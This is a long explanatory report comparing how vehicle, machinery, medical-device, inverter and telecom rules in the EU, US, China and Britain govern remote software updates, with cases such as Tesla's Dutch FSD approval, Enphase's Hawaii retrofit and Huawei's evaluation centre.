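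*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved changes to the system on 3 November at Tesla's request. The speed margin fell from 50% to 10% and now resets to zero each time the car starts, and the system has a more modest name, Tesla Assisted Driving. According to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, RDW found no negative effect on how the car drives and left the approval documents unchanged. It also informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted its approval.

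An update can therefore change how fast a car may travel without any amendment to its approval. This is reasonable when the new limit is stricter, because a car that obeys it also obeys the old one. But the identification number would not have to change either, so an inspector who checked only that number would not know that the car behaves differently. The change would appear in the register, which the manufacturer itself keeps.

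### What approval in advance achieves

RDW could refuse the system, which gave governments a way to influence its software. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* reports that Germany supported EU-wide approval on the condition that Tesla capped the speed allowance at 10%, and that the renaming was part of the same talks. RDW approved further restrictions on 16 November, including a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to San Vicente's *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population. ETSC, a European road safety organization, expects in its *Q&A* (2026) that the vote might take place on 15 December.

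RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* also describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority, over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. By around June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven another 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents". That is 13 times the distance RDW had for its original decision, collected in a little over two months. Ruling out rare failures takes so many hours that most of the evidence about a system like this will come after its release. RDW therefore requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly for now. The Dutch record comes from cars with attentive drivers, though, so it would be a poor guide to how the software would perform alone.

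Repeating an examination of that size for every update would be impractical, and manufacturers have reasons to keep even the first one short. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and balked at a bill of €365,000. Manufacturers can also choose which EU country's authority to apply to, so a slow or strict authority may lose work to another, although the other member states can still vote against the result.

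Regulation 156 covers more than ordinary firmware. It defines software as "digital data and instruction", which would include an AI model's weights, and it counts a change of configuration parameters as an update. But the definition applies to a car's own electronic control systems. If a carmaker ran a model in a data centre, as some robot makers do, it is doubtful whether replacing that model would count as an update.

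The regulation gives owners very little control over updates. The manufacturer must be able to tell the "vehicle user" what an update is for and what it changes before it is installed, but the regulation contains no general right to refuse it. The definition of "vehicle user" includes the manufacturer's own employees, so, read literally, the manufacturer could comply by informing only them. The regulation does require the car to be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state if an installation fails.

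National law can complicate this because countries register each car individually. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonize their rules so that manufacturers could update cars already on the road. The UN's working group is still extending the system. In September 2026 it received a proposal to amend all the relevant vehicle regulations it is responsible for, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks such rules.

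### Release first, recall later

In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own vehicles. According to RDW, the US authority checks them once they are in use. The same applies to updates, so Tesla can send new driving software to its US customers without prior approval.

If a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days and repair them free of charge. This legally counts as a recall even if the repair is an OTA update. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself.

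In December 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo had finished installing the corrected software by 17 November, before it filed the recall. Nobody outside the company had to test the correction before it was installed, and the school district in Austin, Texas, kept reporting violations afterward.

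The recall therefore documented a change that Waymo had already made. This was useful because it gave the public a description of the fault and gave NHTSA something to check the company against. Releasing the correction first was also sensible, since a review of several weeks would have left all the cars driving with the known fault. The weakness of the US approach is that it applies the same rule to new abilities. A company can release software that lets cars drive in places they have never driven before, and NHTSA may learn of a problem only from the first accidents.

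A manufacturer has to file a recall if it describes an update as a repair for a safety defect. It can release the same change without a recall by describing it as a general improvement, unless NHTSA finds out about the defect and disagrees.

### China's filing system

Since 2022, China has required carmakers to file their updates with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before releasing them. If an update does not affect safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the carmaker can release it once it has filed. If it does affect any of these, the carmaker also has to submit evidence that the car still meets the requirements. The ministry must approve an update that adds automated driving in which the driver no longer has to watch the road constantly.

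The ministry and China's market regulator tightened these rules in February 2025. They prohibited carmakers from releasing updates without filing them first and from using updates to conceal defects. Carmakers that change a car's registered technical parameters must also formally amend its market authorization. Since January 2026, new models have had to meet a national standard on software updates, GB 44496, which resembles Regulation 156.

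China also uses recalls. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7 cars because their motorway assistance could fail to recognize some hazards or respond to them properly. Xiaomi corrected the fault with an OTA update.

China's ministry learns about every filed update before release, including those a European carmaker would only record in its own files. This helps the ministry notice if a company changes its cars too often or calls a large change a small one. But the process relies on a description of the software rather than a test, and an update with a hidden trigger would come with an ordinary description.

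### What counts as a substantial modification of a robot

Europe has no equivalent of Regulation 156 for robots, and most machines don't need an authority's approval. The manufacturer assesses the risks, declares that the machine complies with EU law and puts the CE mark on it. An outside body must be involved only for some dangerous categories. *Overview of the most important changes*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, lists six product groups that manufacturers can no longer assess themselves under the new rules. Two of these concern machine learning that performs a safety function and whose behaviour can evolve. A model that detects people and stops the robot might therefore need outside assessment, whereas one that only chooses where to put boxes would not.

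The new rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, and machines placed on the market before then fall under a 2006 directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. Under the new regulation, a later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". The change can be physical or digital, and it has to meet three conditions:

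- The change "is not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer".
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- That hazard or risk requires certain new protection. This means either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

An update must meet all three conditions to count as a substantial modification, so a dangerous update can fall outside the definition. Suppose a new model makes a robot drop boxes more often near people. The risk has increased, but the remedy is to train a better model, which requires no guard or protective device. On a literal reading, the update is not a substantial modification, even if nobody planned the change.

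According to the certification company Nemko, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment and CE marking. This rule makes sense for a factory owner who buys a machine and rebuilds it, but it fits less well when the original manufacturer sends an update, because the manufacturer already has those duties.

### Do planned changes escape reassessment?

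The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes "planned by the manufacturer", but it does not specify by when the manufacturer must have planned them. Vendors plan their own updates, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. On the broadest reading, even an update that the vendor thought of five years after selling the robot would count as planned, and no vendor's update could ever be a substantial modification.

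A narrower reading seems more sensible. The regulation defines a machine's lifetime to include digital modifications "foreseen by the manufacturer", and the manufacturer has to consider the whole lifetime when it first assesses the risks. An update would then avoid reassessment only if the original assessment had covered it. The vendor could not cover every future model by writing "we may improve the model" in the technical file. But the vendor writes the file, and for most robots no outside body reads it before sale. Until courts or official guidance settle the question, vendors will probably prefer the broad reading.

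The EU's other two definitions differ on this point. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". This ties the exemption to a particular document and date. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For systems that keep learning after sale, the act exempts changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

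The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with software, defines a change as substantial if it affects compliance with those requirements or modifies the product's intended purpose. The definition does not exempt planned changes, although the act's introductory recitals do mention changes that the manufacturer foresaw in its first risk assessment. Under the recitals, a security update that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose is not normally substantial.

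| Law | Is a planned change exempt? | When must the manufacturer have planned it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | The definition sets no date |
| AI Act | Yes | By the first conformity assessment |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not in the definition, but the recitals give some weight to planning | By the first risk assessment |

A robot can fall under more than one of these laws, so an update could count as substantial under cybersecurity law but not under machine-safety law. For instance, adding a remote-control app might not require a new guard but could give attackers a new way in.

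Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A robot sold before that date has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it later. This gives vendors of older robots a reason to describe their updates as minor.

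Unlike Regulation 156, the same act will require manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new features where technically possible. An owner could then install a security patch and decline a new walking style. The act will also require an easy way to opt out of automatic security updates.

A vendor remains responsible for an update that avoids reassessment. National authorities can order the vendor to correct or withdraw a dangerous robot, whatever it called the update. The Machinery Regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions loaded after sale, kept for five years from each upload. For products sold after 9 December 2026, new EU liability rules let injured people claim compensation for defects caused by updates under the manufacturer's control. These measures all work after something has gone wrong, as a US recall does.

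### The AI Act after June 2026

Many industrial robots would have had to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. In June 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to avoid this. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the act no longer applies directly to products covered by the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation.

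The amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Those for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

For a warehouse robot, the exemption matters more than the delay because it replaces the AI Act's fairly precise exemption for planned changes with the Machinery Regulation's vaguer one. The Commission could copy the AI Act's stricter wording into its new requirements. If it does not, a robot maker will have more freedom to change its AI model than under the original act.

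Home robots are harder to classify. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi clearly qualifies, but it is unsettled whether a humanoid that does chores is a household appliance. If it is, the exemption for machinery does not cover it, and the AI Act could apply directly if the robot's AI counts as high-risk. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment, which most household products don't.

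### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a third approach, for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new application if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suited devices that changed every few years, but not AI models that improve with each new batch of data. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

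The FDA's guidance, finalized in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol for making them that specifies the retraining data, the tests and the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

A hypothetical program detects 92% of cases of bleeding in brain scans, and its manufacturer wants it to work with new models of scanner. The plan might allow retraining on images from those scanners as long as the new version still detects at least 92% of cases in test scans not used for training. The manufacturer could release a version that meets this threshold straight away, but the plan would not cover one that detects only 90%. A version that looked for tumours would need a new application, because a plan has to stay within the device's intended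 use.

If the plan compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point, ten updates could each pass and together reduce detection from 92% to 82%. Comparing every version with the one the FDA first approved prevents this. Reusing the same test scans creates a different problem, because engineers gradually learn which changes raise the score on those particular scans.

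Both the FDA and the EU's machinery rules exempt planned changes from fresh approval, but the FDA reviews the plan and can reject it. The FDA also requires a measurable result, not just a vague intention to improve the product. In return, the company knows what it may release and can do so without waiting.

Approving changes in advance would work well for some robot updates. An authority could approve any walking speed up to a certain limit, provided the robot stopped within a set distance in a set number of trials. It would work less well for a general-purpose model that can attempt thousands of household tasks, because nobody could list all the ways the model might change, let alone set a passing score for each.

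### Three updates under each set of rules

Suppose a two-legged robot carries boxes in a fenced area of a European warehouse. It walks at 1 metre per second. A laser scanner stops it if a person comes within half a metre, for example when a technician goes inside the fence. Its vendor prepares three updates:

- a security patch that closes a hole in the login system;
- firmware that raises the walking speed to 1.5 metres per second;
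- a new AI model that lets the robot work beside people, without the fence.

Every regime lets the vendor release the security patch without a new assessment, because the patch creates no hazard and doesn't change the purpose or any approved property. China's regime would require a filing first.

A 50% increase in walking speed can nearly double the robot's stopping distance. If the robot takes 0.25 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, at the old speed of 1 metre per second it travels 0.25 metres before it starts to slow and 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres while stopping, or 0.5 metres in all. The scanner's half-metre limit is just enough for someone standing still. At the new speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.375 metres and then 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres, a total of 0.94, so it would hit the technician.

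The vendor must therefore raise the scanner's limit to about a metre. Even if nobody had planned the change, it might not be a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation, because the definition refers to adding a protective device and the vendor would be adjusting an existing one. If the old scanner's range were too short and the robot needed a second scanner, the change would probably count as a substantial modification, although the difference in danger between the two cases is small.

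The third update introduces a new hazard because people will be within reach of the robot all day. Without the fence, the robot probably needs new protective devices, such as sensors that limit the force of its arms. If the vendor did not foresee this use, the update is a substantial modification. If the vendor designed the robot for shared work from the start, assessed the risks and released the necessary model later, the update needs no new assessment.

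The table applies every regime to the same three updates, treating the robot as a car or a medical device where necessary. Under current European law, only the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act would actually apply to the robot's updates, each from its starting date.

| Rules | Security patch | Faster walking | Working beside people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Vendor decides before release and keeps a record | Vendor notifies the authority, which decides before release | Authority decides before release, probably after new tests |
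| US vehicle rules | Vendor decides; authority can act after release | Same | Same |
| China's vehicle rules | Vendor files before release | Vendor files evidence before release; ministry decides if a registered parameter changes | Ministry decides before release |
| Machinery Regulation | Vendor decides before release | Vendor decides before release, probably without a new assessment | Vendor decides if it planned the change; otherwise a new assessment comes first |
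| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor decides before release | Vendor decides, normally without a new assessment | New assessment before release if the intended purpose changes |
| AI Act, for high-risk AI outside machinery | Vendor decides before release | New assessment only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | New assessment before release unless the first one covered it |
| FDA change control plan | Vendor decides before release | Vendor decides if the approved plan covers the speed; otherwise the FDA does | FDA decides before release |

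Under the EU's product laws, the vendor usually carries out a new assessment itself, and an outside body takes part only for the listed categories. By contrast, the FDA and the vehicle authorities in Europe and China can refuse approval.

The third update also makes it unclear who is modifying the robot, because the vendor supplies the model but the warehouse takes down the fence. Pilz warns that the operator of a substantially modified machine becomes its manufacturer, with all the duties that involves. A warehouse that accepts a new model and rearranges its floor could therefore become legally responsible for a robot whose software it cannot inspect or change. Before removing the fence, the warehouse would be wise to get the vendor's written confirmation that the original assessment covers work without one.

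## What do inverter standards require of remote changes?

Most cybersecurity standards for inverters require the device to check where an update comes from. Separate standards specify how the inverter must respond to the grid, but laboratories test that response before sale and seldom repeat the test in the field. Almost nothing in either kind of standard prevents a vendor with valid credentials from changing a whole fleet of inverters without anyone else's approval.

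### 800,000 inverters in a day

Ride-through settings determine how long an inverter stays connected when the grid's voltage or frequency leaves its normal range. Older rules made small solar systems disconnect almost immediately so they would not keep an isolated stretch of wire live. This became dangerous once solar supplied a large share of power, because a small disturbance could disconnect thousands of systems and grow into a large one.

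By 2015, 12% of Hawaii's residential customers had rooftop solar, and more than 60% of the systems used microinverters from the US company Enphase. Enphase and the utility, Hawaiian Electric, worked out more tolerant ride-through settings. Enphase then sent them to about 800,000 microinverters in a single day, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*. The firmware was already flexible enough that Enphase only had to send new parameters. In *Enphase's software-defined microinverters and remote upgrade capability*, Enphase estimates that avoiding technician visits saved "tens of millions of dollars", which is believable given the German experience.

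Germany used to require many solar systems to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. On a sunny day, about 9 gigawatts could have shut down at once, three times what Europe's reserve can cover, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi). The grid technology forum FNN expected most changes to require a site visit, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems well above 100 kilowatts. Its *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) set out a plan to change about 315,000 systems over three years, at a cost of €65–175 million.

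The retrofit took longer and probably cost more. The ordinance behind it, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), required local grid operators to send a qualified electrician to each system, with a final deadline at the end of 2014. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that electricians had finished about half of some 400,000 systems by August of that year. Solar Industry's *Utilities Tackle Smart Inverter Deployment* counts roughly 440,000 systems and describes the work as far from complete at the end of 2015. It gives cost estimates from €100 million to over €300 million, which works out to about €230 to more than €680 per system.

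Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) report in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, a study for the same ministry, that the 50.2-hertz retrofit was complete. They put the whole solar programme at about 500,000 systems, including larger plants with a different frequency problem. Even after the retrofit, small systems that might still disconnect too early could have been supplying up to 3.35 gigawatts, slightly above Germany's limit of 3.16 gigawatts.

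A remote connection would clearly have saved the German programme years, but the comparison slightly overstates the advantage of remote access. Enphase was changing its own products over a link it had designed, whereas the German programme had to coordinate many manufacturers, installers and grid operators, and some of the inverters needed new firmware.

With the slow German method, an electrician who entered a wrong value at least affected only one site. Going by the figures in Greentech Media's *Can Microinverters Stabilize Hawaii's Shaky Grid?*, a wrong value from Enphase could have reached 140 megawatts of Hawaii's solar capacity in a day, while the state's largest fossil-fuel plant produces 180 megawatts. The German ordinance also required older inverters that could not reduce their output gradually to each disconnect at one of several frequencies between 50.25 and 51 hertz, so that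 they would not all stop together. Remote updates make it very easy to give every unit the same threshold, and ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) warns that a threshold shared by many units can endanger the whole interconnected grid.

### Standards for behaviour on the grid

IEEE 1547, from the engineering association IEEE, is the main US standard for how small generators respond to conditions on the grid. For example, if the voltage falls to 60% of normal, an inverter in the strictest of the standard's three categories has to keep operating for at least 10 seconds. The standard gives default settings and permitted ranges, and the grid operator can choose values within those ranges. The standard is itself voluntary, but state regulators and utilities make it a condition of connecting to the grid.

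Laboratories use the product standard UL 1741 to test inverters for electrical safety and compliance with IEEE 1547. The US government borrowed from it when defining which foreign inverters to restrict. European equivalents include EN 50549 and Germany's VDE-AR-N 4105, which the 2012 ordinance made a legal requirement for the retrofit.

Neither IEEE 1547 nor UL 1741 requires an inverter to check the signature on an update. In April 2025 UL 1741 gained a section called "Cybersecurity (Optional)", which Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2025) reproduces. If a manufacturer claims that its inverter meets one of four listed security documents, the laboratory must test that claim, but a manufacturer can get an inverter certified without making such a claim. Intertek will apply the new edition from October 2027.

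The rules on retesting are somewhat better. Under the 2018 edition of IEEE 1547, the grid operator may require new checks after a functional change to the firmware or a change to the protection settings. Certificates can also be tied to a particular firmware version. A certificate SMA publishes for its home inverters is valid for version 2.34.6.R, and an earlier UL certificate for the same product line covers 2.24.4.R. The California Energy Commission's *Inverter Listing Request Instructions* (2022) also require a test report that specifies the firmware version before an inverter can join the state's list of approved equipment.

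These documents establish which version a laboratory tested. They do not stop an inverter on a roof from installing the next one.

### Standards for access and updates

*Recommendations for Solar Energy Cybersecurity* (Johnson, Hurtado et al., 2023) lists unencrypted or unauthenticated firmware updates among the solar industry's weaknesses. Several standards now address this problem, but inverter makers in the United States can usually ignore them.

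IEEE 1547.3, published in 2023, is a guide to cybersecurity for small generators. It covers the whole path from the device to the control centre. Because systems differ so much, IEEE presents its contents as "guidelines and recommendations", which a manufacturer can follow selectively.

UL 2941 is more useful to a buyer because a laboratory can test a device against it. It covers secure firmware updates and checks that an update is authentic and intact, according to UL Solutions' *Cybersecurity for Distributed Energy and Inverter-Based Resources*. *Cybersecurity Standards*, from NLR, the US national laboratory that helped to develop UL 2941, also lists nonrepudiation, which means that someone who made a change cannot plausibly deny it later. UL Solutions introduced the testing as an optional addition to UL 1741 and launched a certification programme in February 2026, according to PV Tech's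 *UL Solutions releases cybersecurity certification programme for PV inverters* (2026).

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems. Part 4-2 covers individual devices and has four security levels. At the lowest level, a device only has to support updates. From the second level up, it must verify that an update is authentic and intact before installing it. If a manufacturer says a device complies with IEC 62443 without giving the part and level, readers can't tell whether the device has to verify its updates.

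Since August 2025, EU radio law has required internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks. This covers inverters with Wi-Fi or a cellular modem, but not those with only a wired connection. A manufacturer that follows the EN 18031 standard can generally presume that it complies with the law, although it may prove compliance in another way. The standard requires devices to verify updates, and a digital signature is one of several accepted methods. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will extend security requirements to wired inverters.

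The SunSpec Alliance, a trade association for solar and storage companies, has its own certification programme. According to its *What Manufacturers Need to Know Now* (2026), the programme covers signed firmware, secure boot and a log of system changes, and the association records a checksum of the certified firmware.

| Standard | Check on updates | Permissions | Logging | After a firmware change | Status |
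|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1547 | None | Grid operator chooses settings within set ranges | No rule for updates | Grid operator may require new checks | Condition of connection in much of the US |
| UL 1741 | Only if the maker claims a security standard | Same | Same | Certificate may name one version | Usual condition of connection in the US |
| IEEE 1547.3 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | No certificate to renew | Voluntary guide |
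| UL 2941 | Authenticity and integrity | Access controls | Evidence of who acted | Certifier decides what to retest | Voluntary |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | Authenticity and integrity, from level 2 | User permissions, with dual approval at level 4 | Includes configuration changes | Depends on the certification scheme | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it |
| SunSpec certification | Signed firmware | Different rights for different roles | Access attempts and system changes | New certification, with testing according to the change | Voluntary |
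| EN 18031-1 | Authenticity and integrity | Access controls | None in this part | Maker must keep the product compliant | Voluntary route to meeting EU law |

Under the draft rules in SunSpec Alliance's *SunSpec Cybersecurity Certification Program* (2024), a certificate never expires, but it covers only one hardware and software version. The rules sort changes into four classes. Class 1 changes, such as new display hardware, get a new certificate automatically. For class 2 changes, such as a newer version of the same operating system, the vendor itself tests the inverter and submits the results. Class 3 changes may need limited retesting at an authorized laboratory, and class 4 changes need completely new tests.

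Changes to software that controls power are in class 3, while changes to the logging system are in class 4. For the grid, the order should be reversed, but it suits a cybersecurity certificate because the laboratory checks whether the inverter keeps proper records, not whether it stays connected when the voltage falls.

### Who would notice a changed setting?

Suppose a vendor releases firmware that mistakenly makes inverters disconnect after a tenth of a second of low voltage, when they should tolerate it for 10 seconds. The vendor has signed the file correctly, so every inverter in the fleet accepts it.

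After an update that contains a mistake, the inverter may produce as much power as before on an ordinary day, and its owner sees nothing unusual in the app. The certification laboratory still has a report on the previous version and may not hear of the new one until the vendor applies for a new certificate. If the vendor applies to SunSpec, a laboratory might retest the security functions and miss the mistake. If the vendor changes only the parameters, as Enphase did in Hawaii, the firmware version stays the same. SunSpec's list of changes includes security settings but not grid settings.

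The grid operator has the best reason to check an inverter's settings. IEEE 1547 requires inverters to have an interface through which an operator can read them, but this interface is rarely connected in home systems. The values also come from the same firmware the operator is trying to check, and even firmware that hasn't been tampered with can report them incorrectly. SunSpec Alliance's *Communication Interface Defects Revealed In UL 1741 SB Certified Inverters* describes an evaluator who tested a variety of certified inverters and found faults in many of them, including incorrect power settings and voltage-control settings that did not work.

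The vendor might be the first to notice a problem. Enphase's chief executive told Greentech Media in 2015 that the company often had "more insight into the grid performance than the utility does". That insight helps with a mistake, but not with a deliberate change.

Otherwise, the first sign would probably be thousands of systems disconnecting at once during a real voltage dip. A laboratory could find the mistake sooner by buying a few inverters, letting them update like everyone else's, and repeating the ride-through test after each release. That would be cheap compared with sending electricians to 440,000 roofs, but none of the standards in the table requires it.

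### A verified vendor can act alone

Under nearly all of these standards, a change is authorized if whoever makes it has the right credentials. A vendor's own update meets that test by definition, so stricter authentication would not have prevented Deye's 2024 lock.

In *Cybersecurity Standards for Distributed Energy Resources*, a gap analysis from a US national laboratory, MaGill and Saleem (2025) rate "unauthorized control of inverter functions" as a high risk. They identify five gaps in the existing standards: poor coverage of problems specific to small generators, complexity, old equipment, slow adoption and a lack of harmonization. None of these concerns what an authorized vendor may do to its own fleet. SunSpec rates its protection against unauthorized remote shutdown as strong, provided that evaluators examine every remote interface. An undocumented radio would prevent evaluators from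 meeting that condition, and the rating does not cover a shutdown by the vendor.

IEC 62443-4-2 contains a partial exception. At security level 4, which is meant to protect against highly capable attackers, a device must support approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect an industrial process. This could in principle cover a new ride-through setting. But the requirement was written with plant operators in mind, and two employees of the same vendor could give both approvals. Level 4 would also be ambitious for a home inverter.

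Certification also covers one model at a time, so an update for 50 inverters goes through the same checks as an update for 5 million. None of the certifications in the table limits how many gigawatts a vendor may change in one day. Such a limit would be easy to write and would have slowed the Hawaiian retrofit only slightly. MaGill and Saleem expect a comprehensive revision of UL 2941 in 2027 and the next IEEE 1547 in 2028, and both would be obvious places to add the limit.

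### Standards instead of bans

After the United States restricted foreign-produced inverters in July 2026, the SunSpec Alliance welcomed the attention to cybersecurity but said the government had arguably confused cybersecurity with trade policy. It wants manufacturers in every country to adopt the same open standards, which it thinks would deal with the security risks while keeping markets competitive. It also says that solar, wind and batteries make up 93% of the large-scale generating capacity planned in the United States for 2026, so disruption to the inverter supply affects most new power plants.

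This is a good argument if the concern is outside attackers. The flaws in AP Systems' microinverters would have been just as dangerous in an American product, and restricting new imports does not fix inverters that are already installed. SunSpec has a commercial interest because it sells certification, but that does not make the point wrong. The argument is much weaker if the concern is that a government might give the vendor orders, because a vendor can hold every certificate in the table and still obey them.

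Voluntary adoption has also been slow. MaGill and Saleem attribute this partly to the cost of redesigning products, which a manufacturer has little reason to bear if its competitors don't. In *Inverter & Supply Chain Cybersecurity*, SEIA acknowledges that the United States still has no common framework for all solar and storage systems, and asks policymakers to develop unified requirements and ensure compliance. SEIA also wants incentives for domestic manufacturing, and cites growth of nearly 50% in US inverter manufacturing since the end of 2024.

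Compulsory standards could limit what domestic vendors can do to their own fleets, which a ban on foreign equipment cannot do. To set that limit, regulators would have to add a rule about who must agree to an update, but the industry's proposals concentrate on proving who sent it.

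## How have telecom, software and car rules restricted updates by a supplier's nationality?

When governments restrict suppliers by nationality, they usually stop new sales first and let products already in use keep receiving updates for a while. Britain gave its telecom companies until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, and the US rule on Chinese and Russian car technology does not apply to cars already on the road. In 2024 the United States went further and banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from updating products its US customers had already installed. Shortly before the ban took effect, Kaspersky used its update channel to install another company's antivirus on many of those customers' computers.

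### Can a vendor refuse its own government?

A company's home government may be able to order it to misuse its access to devices abroad. Inspecting the devices can show whether a vendor is careless or has already hidden something, but it gives little protection against a future order, because the vendor could carry it out with an update that nobody has inspected. A country that fears such an order therefore has to consider which governments could give one to the vendor.

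The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, used this argument to justify its restrictions on cars. Its *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) lists four Chinese laws that could compel a company to help the security services, including the National Intelligence Law of 2017, and says that China often forbids companies to disclose such requests. Chinese rules also require companies to report security flaws to the authorities before fixing them, so the government could learn of a flaw while every customer's product still has it.

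Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request their help. Neither article mentions software updates or sabotage. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organizations.

Huawei gave US regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law does not let the government make companies plant back doors. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company would refuse any such request. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, objected that the law's wording matters less than whether a Chinese company could defy its government in practice. Clarke has the better argument, since a right to refuse offers little protection unless a court would uphold it against the security services.

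Chinese vendors also have a commercial reason to refuse, because they could lose most of their foreign customers after one proven case of sabotage. One commenter on the car rule called the threats hypothetical and said that Chinese and Russian companies would want to avoid causing a conflict. BIS conceded that many of the risks lie in the future, but replied that a government might decide the strategic benefit was worth the harm. This is plausible in a war, when the government would care less about a company's exports.

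Other governments can compel their companies too. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limit on passcode guesses from a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone would have accepted the software only with Apple's signature, so the court was in effect ordering an update. Apple fought the order publicly, and the government dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. Britain can secretly order companies to change their products, and in 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after press reports of such an order.

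The Apple case shows that a democracy may try to compel an update and that a company there can resist in open court. Secret orders are harder to judge because outsiders rarely learn how often companies resist them. China has its own reasons to distrust American vendors, and has kept Teslas away from some military sites. The compulsion argument therefore gives every country, not only China's rivals, reason to worry about vendors from states it might one day be in conflict with.

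A nationality rule also doesn't stop intruders from hijacking the updates of a permitted supplier. As evidence of the Russian threat, BIS cites the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence hid malware in a software update that affected more than 18,000 users, including nine US government agencies. But SolarWinds is an American company, so a ban on Russian suppliers would not have stopped the attack.

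### What Britain could verify about Huawei

Britain first tried inspection, under unusually good conditions. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Its staff had British security clearance and access to Huawei's source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) records that Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary. Despite this potential conflict of interest, auditors from Ernst & Young found no major concern about the centre's independence, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

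The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board, led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported each year on the centre's work. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was still satisfied that this work had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018) offered only "limited assurance".

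One reason was that Huawei's builds were not reliably reproducible, so the centre could not confirm that the software running in British networks matched the source code it had reviewed. The telecom news site Commsrisk quotes the NCSC as aiming to make this comparison for every product version in use in Britain. The centre would therefore have had to repeat the work after each update.

The other reason was Huawei's use of software from other companies. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* describes poor control over these components, including ones critical to security. The original makers' long-term support for some of them was due to end in 2020. Huawei might then have been unable to fix a security hole in its own equipment, even if it wanted to.

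The board again gave only limited assurance in 2019. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that it did not blame the Chinese state for the defects. According to Converge Digest, the next year's report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and the board had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its planned improvements. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* covers a later report that found "considerable progress" in some areas but "no overall improvement" in software quality.

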